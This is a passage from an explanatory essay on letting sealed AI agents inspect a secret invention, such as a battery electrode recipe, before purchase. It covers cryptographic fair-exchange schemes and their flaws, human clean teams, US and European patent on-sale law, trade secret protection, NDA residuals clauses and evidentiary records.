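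The researchers proposed several repairs, including having both sides generate the starting numbers together or having the seller check them more thoroughly. In Electric Coin Co.'s *Pay-to-sudoku Revisited*, Bowe recommended the joint method, which his company had used for its digital currency, Zcash. *WI Is Not Enough* later showed that the 2017 paper's main repairs were insufficient and presented an attack on the repaired scheme.

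Maxwell's general idea survived, and newer designs avoid the starting numbers. The episode is still a warning to anyone selling a secret, because the description sounded convincing and the demonstration worked, yet more than a year passed before anyone published the flaw. If a buyer had exploited it in the meantime, the seller would have seen what looked like an ordinary failed sale.

### Applying the method to a recipe

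A program can check a Sudoku solution, but not whether an additive stops a battery electrode from cracking. It can, however, check that a file is the same one somebody else has already examined. If a buyer agent inspects the recipe in a TEE, the TEE can sign the recipe's fingerprint along with the agent's verdict. The inventor can then prove that her encrypted file contains a recipe with that fingerprint, and the manufacturer pays for the key. This would meet the requirement that the buyer gets exactly what the agent inspected. The proof is unnecessary if the TEE itself releases both the recipe and the payment.

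For a large dataset, the seller can show a random sample instead. In Paypub, a 2014 proposal mentioned by Bitcoin Core, the buyer sees a random part of the data and the seller must unlock the rest to collect the payment. This lets people judge things that no program can, but it also makes it easier for the seller to cheat. If 5% of the inventor's 5,000 charging tests were fake, a sample of 50 would include at least one fake about 92% of the time. If only 1% were fake, the chance would be about 40%. The manufacturer would still have to recognise the fake.

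In the usual sequence, as *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) describes it, the buyer also looks at a preview first, then agrees to a price and begins the exchange. But the seller of a recipe that consists of one additive and one temperature can't offer a preview without giving away valuable information.

### The forklift that was an elephant

The inventor could ask an independent laboratory to certify certain properties of her electrode, and then prove in zero knowledge that her recipe has them. Stephenson and colleagues explain why this might not be enough. In their example, a buyer wants a forklift and receives proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds while using less than a certain amount of gasoline. After paying, he finds he has bought an elephant. Everything the seller proved is true, but the buyer never thought to ask whether the item drinks 40 gallons of water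 a day or suffers from emotional neglect.

The manufacturer could make the same kind of mistake. It might ask for proof that the electrode survives 2,000 charging cycles and costs no more than its current one, then discover that the additive is toxic or available only from a competitor. It could ask more questions, but each proof takes computation, and it would have to guess which questions matter, which is much harder without knowing what the additive is. If it asked about every relevant property, the answers might well identify the additive.

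The argument is weaker for familiar goods. A Sudoku solution has no hidden properties that matter, and a company that has bought a hundred similar datasets knows what usually goes wrong with them. But an invention is valuable partly because it is new, so its buyer is more likely to face a problem they didn't think to ask about. An agent that reads the whole recipe can notice the toxic additive and decline without telling the manufacturer why. The agent needs enough knowledge to recognize the problem, but nobody has to think of the question in advance.

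### Charging for the fact that it works

Stephenson and colleagues also object that a proof can reveal something valuable before the buyer pays. In the earlier example, learning that one of 1,000 additives worked made searching for it worthwhile for the manufacturer.

Campanelli and colleagues noticed a similar problem with software bugs. A company that receives proof of a serious bug may delay its product's release and avoid expensive damage without paying for the details. For such cases, they designed a different payment, in which the finder publishes the fingerprint of a key and proves a conditional statement: "If I have found a bug, I know this key, and if I haven't, I almost certainly don't." The statement is true either way, so the proof doesn't reveal whether the finder has a bug. The company then offers money for the key, and doesn't learn that the bug exists until the finder collects.

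An inventor with a signed laboratory certificate could in principle use the same method to charge a buyer for learning that her additive works. But *WI Is Not Enough* found that the 2017 version of this payment was insecure too, because the buyer could learn the answer without paying. Even a secure version would cover only the facts the manufacturer thought to ask about, so it could still end up buying something unsuitable.

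### Running the agent on encrypted text

Cryptography could also hide the whole inspection if the language model ran on a recipe that stayed encrypted or split into random shares, one for each side. After a failed deal the inventor could delete her share, and whatever the manufacturer had kept would be meaningless. She wouldn't need to trust a chipmaker or a data centre, so this would be better evidence of forgetting than an attestation.

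The drawback is speed, which Duddu and He put at hundreds of seconds per token. An agent that wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict would need about a week at the five minutes per token mentioned earlier for a 7-billion-parameter model.

A week might be acceptable for a $300,000 purchase. The larger problem is that a model of this size is bad at evaluating battery chemistry, and a bigger one would take longer. The encryption also doesn't restrict what the model puts in its answer, so the inventor would still need a limit on the output.

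Stephenson and colleagues also discuss indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it without learning how it works. The manufacturer could receive a scrambled program that contained both the recipe and the agents and output only "agree" or "disagree". This remains mostly theoretical. The program also couldn't keep a record of earlier runs by itself, so the manufacturer could keep trying different prices unless something else, such as a blockchain, counted the attempts.

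### Human inspectors

The older remedy is to hire a person to look. When competitors plan a merger, competition law limits what they can tell each other before it closes, so they often appoint a clean team, a small group that usually includes outside lawyers and consultants. The team studies both companies' prices, costs and contracts and passes on only approved summaries. The members promise to keep the details secret. If employees take part and the merger fails, the rules may keep them out of sales or pricing jobs for some time.

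The companies can't make team members forget what they know, so those job restrictions keep them away from work where they could use it. Similarly, the inventor could ask an independent chemist to inspect the recipe, report only whether it works, and stay out of electrode research for two years. But the chemists best qualified to judge her recipe earn their living in that field, so they would want a high fee or refuse.

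A human inspector, such as a chemist who examines an inventor's recipe, has some advantages over a buyer agent. The inventor can check the chemist's past work and references, and can sue if the chemist leaks the recipe, although she may never find out about the leak. The chemist also needs no special hardware. But if the inventor shows her recipe to ten manufacturers and each sends its own expert, ten more people will know it permanently. If the manufacturers used sealed agents instead, nobody else would learn the recipe, provided the hardware and the output limits held.

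The chemist's main advantage is the ability to make the electrode in a laboratory. The inventor could try to keep the recipe secret by supplying finished electrodes for testing under a contract that forbids chemical analysis. The tests would show that those electrodes last, but not that her recipe produces them. Somebody has to follow the recipe to confirm that, and that person will remember it.

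## Helsinn v. Teva: what a confidential offer does to patent and trade secret rights

An inventor who shows or sells an invention in confidence can lose legal rights in it, even if nobody leaks anything. Sealed inspection is for material that is still secret, which means inventions with no patent application, applications that the patent office hasn't yet published (it normally publishes them 18 months after the first filing), and know-how around a patent, such as mixing times that make a process reliable. Published patents don't need it, because anyone can read them.

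The battery inventor hasn't filed anything. She can apply for a patent, which gives her exclusive rights for about 20 years in return for publishing the recipe, or she can keep the recipe as a trade secret, which is protected for as long as it stays secret.

### A sale that came too early

Helsinn, a Swiss drug company, developed a treatment for nausea caused by chemotherapy. In April 2001 it signed licence and supply agreements with the American company MGI, which agreed to buy doses of 0.25 and 0.75 mg if regulators approved them. MGI had to keep Helsinn's information confidential. It published the agreements in a stock-market filing but blacked out the price and the doses, according to a summary of *Helsinn Healthcare S.A. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc.* (2017), a decision by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases.

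Helsinn first applied for a patent on 30 January 2003. US law denies a patent on an invention that was "on sale" before the application, but inventors get a one-year grace period for their own sales, according to Patent Court, a reference site on patent litigation. Helsinn's grace period therefore began on 30 January 2002, and the agreements were made about nine months too early to fall within it.

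When Teva sought approval for a generic version, Helsinn sued it for infringing a patent on the 0.25 mg dose. The trial court sided with Helsinn because the published agreements didn't reveal the dose. The Federal Circuit reversed, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal in *Helsinn Healthcare S. A. v. Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc.* (2019). It held that a commercial sale to a buyer bound to secrecy can put an invention "on sale". Courts had long applied that phrase to secret sales, and Congress kept it when it rewrote the patent statute in 2011. Congress also added "or otherwise available to the public", but the Court didn't think those words changed the older meaning.

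The rule stops an inventor from profiting from an invention in secret for years and then getting 20 years of patent protection. But it can also deny a patent to a small inventor who thinks a confidentiality agreement has preserved all her options.

### Applying the rule to a negotiation between agents

In *Pfaff v. Wells Electronics, Inc.* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an invention is on sale once someone has made a commercial offer to sell it and it is ready for patenting. An invention is ready if the inventor has made it work, or has described it well enough for a skilled person to make it. Pfaff lost his patent because he had accepted a purchase order and sent a manufacturer complete drawings more than a year before he filed.

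A recipe that an agent can appraise properly will usually be detailed enough for a skilled chemist to follow, so it will probably be ready for patenting. The inventor's position then depends on whether there was an offer and what it was for.

Calling the offer something else may not help. Crown Packaging, which made machines for shaping drinks cans, had sent a potential customer a signed "quotation" with a detailed description, a price and delivery terms (Knobbe Martens, *Quotation Letter Found to Constitute Offer Invalidating Patents*). The Federal Circuit treated it as an offer even though Crown had reserved the right to accept or reject any order (IP Update, *Neck or Nothing?*, 2024). So an inventor can't rely on telling her agent to add "subject to human approval" to every price.

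But a recipe isn't a machine. In *In re Kollar* (2002), the Federal Circuit held that licensing a process and passing on the know-how was not a sale of the process. Selling goods made with a secret process is different. In *Celanese v. ITC* (2024), the same court applied the bar to a company that had sold a sweetener made by its own secret process. The likely results for the battery inventor, if she applies for a US patent more than a year later, are these:

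| What happens in the inspection | Likely effect on her US patent |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's agent reads the recipe and declines before anyone makes an offer | None |
| The manufacturer buys only the recipe and the right to use it | Probably none |
| Her agent offers finished electrodes at a stated price, and the manufacturer refuses | She probably loses it |
| The manufacturer buys the recipe and orders electrodes from her | She probably loses it |

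In Stephenson and colleagues' protocol, the manufacturer's agent makes the offer. An offer to buy is not an offer to sell, so if the inventor's agent refuses it, the inventor's patent rights are probably safe.

No reported decision appears to settle whether an AI agent's offer counts as an offer for sale if no person approved it, or if only another program received it before it was erased. Helsinn's deal was less secret, because the public knew it existed. But the Supreme Court relied on earlier cases about secret sales, so secrecy alone is unlikely to protect the inventor's patent rights. Erasing the offer doesn't solve the problem either, because US applicants must tell the patent office about facts they know could defeat their application.

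A private sale doesn't protect her against a rival who applies for a patent first. Suppose she sells electrodes privately in March, a rival applies for a patent on the same additive in June, and she applies in September. If she had published her invention in March, she could disregard the rival's application. Akin Gump's *Federal Circuit* describes a case in which an inventor's private sale didn't count as publication because there was no evidence that anyone except the buyer had learned how the invention worked.

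The simplest precaution is to file first. She can start with a provisional application, which the US patent office doesn't examine or publish. If she files it in January 2027, she has until January 2028 to file full applications, which patent offices would normally publish in July 2028. Until then, she can let sealed agents read the recipe and make offers without endangering a patent on anything the provisional application fully describes. If she withdraws the full applications before publication, she can still keep the recipe as a trade secret.

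### Europe protects confidential disclosures

The European Patent Office (EPO) compares an invention with everything "made available to the public" before the filing date (*General remarks and definition*). Information doesn't count as public if the people who received it agreed to keep it secret and did so (*GL G IV 7.2.2 Agreement on secrecy*). The agreement can be unspoken. A joint venture or a delivery of test samples suggests such an agreement, while an ordinary sale suggests there was none.

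An EPO board of appeal applied this principle in case T 1612/21. A company challenging a patent argued that it had already delivered a similar machine to the carmaker Daimler, but its own witness testified that it generally agreed on secrecy with its customers. Because the company had sold the machine and held nearly all the evidence, it had to remove the doubt this testimony raised. It couldn't, so the board didn't count the machine against the patent.

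Under European rules, a confidential sale like Helsinn's would therefore not normally have invalidated the patent. But Europe has no general one-year grace period for an inventor's own public disclosures. If the manufacturer breaks its promise and publishes the recipe, the inventor can still get a patent only if the publication was an evident abuse against her and she files within six months of it.

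The EPO's wording leaves unclear whether sealed inspection makes a recipe public, because a machine can erase the recipe without anyone having agreed to keep it secret. It would be odd to say that the public had received a recipe no person could read, but the inventor can avoid the argument by also having the manufacturer sign a short secrecy agreement.

### Reasonable steps to keep a secret

If she doesn't want a patent, the recipe has to qualify as a trade secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that has value because others don't know it, if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive similarly requires "reasonable steps". Courts decide what is reasonable from the circumstances.

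On 5 January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, one of the first US rulings on secrets entered into an AI tool. Rebecca Trinidad accused OpenAI of taking AI frameworks she had developed in ChatGPT. She argued that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of the output and that OpenAI had forced those terms on her. The judge dismissed the claim because neither argument showed that she had kept the frameworks secret. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, she lost her trade secret rights when she shared the frameworks with OpenAI, which had no duty to keep them confidential.

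Trinidad had no lawyer and didn't allege taking any precautions, so her case is little guide to how a court would treat a careful inventor. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) argues that a business contract barring the AI provider from training on customers' data or passing it on resembles an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and so may count as a reasonable measure. The article describes the question as open and suggests courts would also look at staff training and who had access. An opponent could point out that even zero-retention contracts may let the provider keep some data to check for abuse.

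In Morgan v. V2X (March 2026), a federal court in Colorado gave a more detailed answer for documents exchanged in a lawsuit. The order, reproduced in Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026), bars anyone from entering confidential material into an AI tool unless a contract stops the provider from training on it or disclosing it to others, except where disclosure is essential to the service. The provider must also delete the material on request, and whoever uses the tool must keep written proof of these terms.

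Unlike such a contract, attested erasure lets the inventor check the program before she sends the recipe. But the order requires contractual protection, so an attestation alone wouldn't satisfy it. The Monsanto rule also depends on whether the recipient has a duty of confidentiality. No court appears to have decided whether attested erasure is a reasonable measure, but it would probably count in her favour, especially with a signed agreement.

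Her position would be weaker if she let the manufacturer run the inspection on its own server, because since the TEE.fail attack, a court could ask why she trusted hardware that its owner can break into. The standard may also rise. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, suggest that AI could start an arms race in which companies have to keep improving their protection.

AI might also make some secrets unprotectable. Trade secret law doesn't cover information that people can readily find by proper means. If a model could work out the additive from published papers, the recipe might no longer qualify as a trade secret, however well the inventor had guarded it. IPWatchdog reported in April 2026 that there was no known decision on this question.

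### Residuals clauses when the reader is a machine

Many NDAs have residuals clauses, which let staff use what they retain in unaided memory so they don't have to unlearn it, according to Wyrick Robbins' *Nondisclosure Agreements*. A sample clause in materials from Minnesota CLE, which trains lawyers, covers only information in "non-tangible form" that staff may have "inadvertently retained", so it excludes written notes.

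This wording is hard to apply to an AI agent. Notes in its memory store are still notes, even if no person wrote them. But if a provider trains a model on the recipe, the model can repeat it without consulting any file, and the manufacturer might argue that this is unaided memory. Terms.Law's *AI In NDAs* (2025) calls such traces "model residuals" and describes three ways for contracts to treat them. The strictest gives the recipient no right to keep weights or embeddings trained on confidential information after the agreement ends. A middle version allows them in the customer's own system during the agreement, but requires the customer to purge or isolate them when it ends. The loosest doesn't mention them and lets the provider reuse the data to "improve the service".

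A sealed inspection removes the reason for a residuals clause, because an agent whose session is gone has nothing to unlearn. Morgan Lewis notes that some parties omit these clauses when the data is highly sensitive, and the inventor should insist on leaving the clause out. If it stays in and the agent sends the engineers a page explaining its verdict, the clause might let them use whatever they remember of that page.

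The agreement also has to permit the inspection. Carta's *AI clauses in NDAs* quotes a typical clause that forbids putting any confidential information into an AI system, public or private, without the owner's consent. If the inventor and the manufacturer had already signed an agreement with that clause, using even a sealed agent would breach it unless the inventor consented.

### A record that doesn't contain the secret

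If the manufacturer launches a similar electrode two years later and the inventor sues, she will have to say exactly what her secret was. In California, she must identify it with "reasonable particularity" before she can demand the manufacturer's documents, while under federal law identifying it is part of proving her case (Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026)). Erasure will have destroyed the agent's copy, so both sides need a record they made during the inspection.

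| What a court may ask | What the record should contain | What this leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| What did she submit, and when? | A fingerprint of the recipe combined with a long random number, dated by an outside timestamp service | That the recipe works, or that she invented it |
| What read it, and where? | The program's code, the attestation, and the host's statement that the machine is in its data centre | That nobody had stolen the signing key or tampered with the machine |
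| What left the machine? | The exact verdict, any price, and the time of release | That the verdict contained no hidden code |
| What had the manufacturer promised? | The signed secrecy agreement | That the manufacturer kept its promise |
| Did the program erase the recipe? | A signed receipt | That no other copy exists |

None of this reveals the additive. The inventor keeps the recipe and the random number herself. In a lawsuit, she gives both to the court under a protective order, and an expert recomputes the fingerprint. If it matches, she can't have rewritten the recipe after seeing the manufacturer's product. If she has lost the random number or the exact file, the fingerprint is useless. The record should leave out the agent's notes and reasoning, which would contain the secret.

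In Definitive Holdings v. Powerteq, a 2026 case about a vehicle software patent, the Federal Circuit accepted source code from a product sold in 1996 as evidence. It held that the code was not hearsay because code is a series of commands (Schwabe's *Definitive Holdings v. Powerteq LLC* (2026)). A witness who had joined the company years after the sale could vouch for the records because he knew how the company kept them. An inspection program's code might be admitted the same way. An attestation would be harder to admit because it is an assertion that a particular program ran, and somebody would have to explain to the court why its signature is reliable.

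A precise record also helps the battery inventor ask for a search that a court will allow. In UEC Holdings v. Hatcher (September 2026), a company accused a former executive of giving its pricing information to a new employer. The trial court ordered an examiner to copy and search the defendants' computers, phones and cloud accounts. An appeals court cancelled the order because it didn't limit whose devices the examiner could search or what to look for, and didn't protect the defendants' own secrets (WilmerHale, *Readily Ascertainable*, 2026). The inventor could ask for the logs of one named machine on one afternoon.

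However, the record may help the manufacturer more than her. It shows that only a sealed program read the recipe, which supports the manufacturer's claim that its engineers found the additive themselves. To win, she would need evidence that the seal had failed or that the recipe had reached the engineers some other way. According to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a judge dismissed xAI's trade secret claims against OpenAI in 2026 for lack of such a link between OpenAI and the secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken.

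The record also shows the date of any offer. If the inventor offered electrodes to the manufacturer during the inspection and waited more than a year to apply for a US patent, a competitor could use her own timestamp to invalidate the patent.
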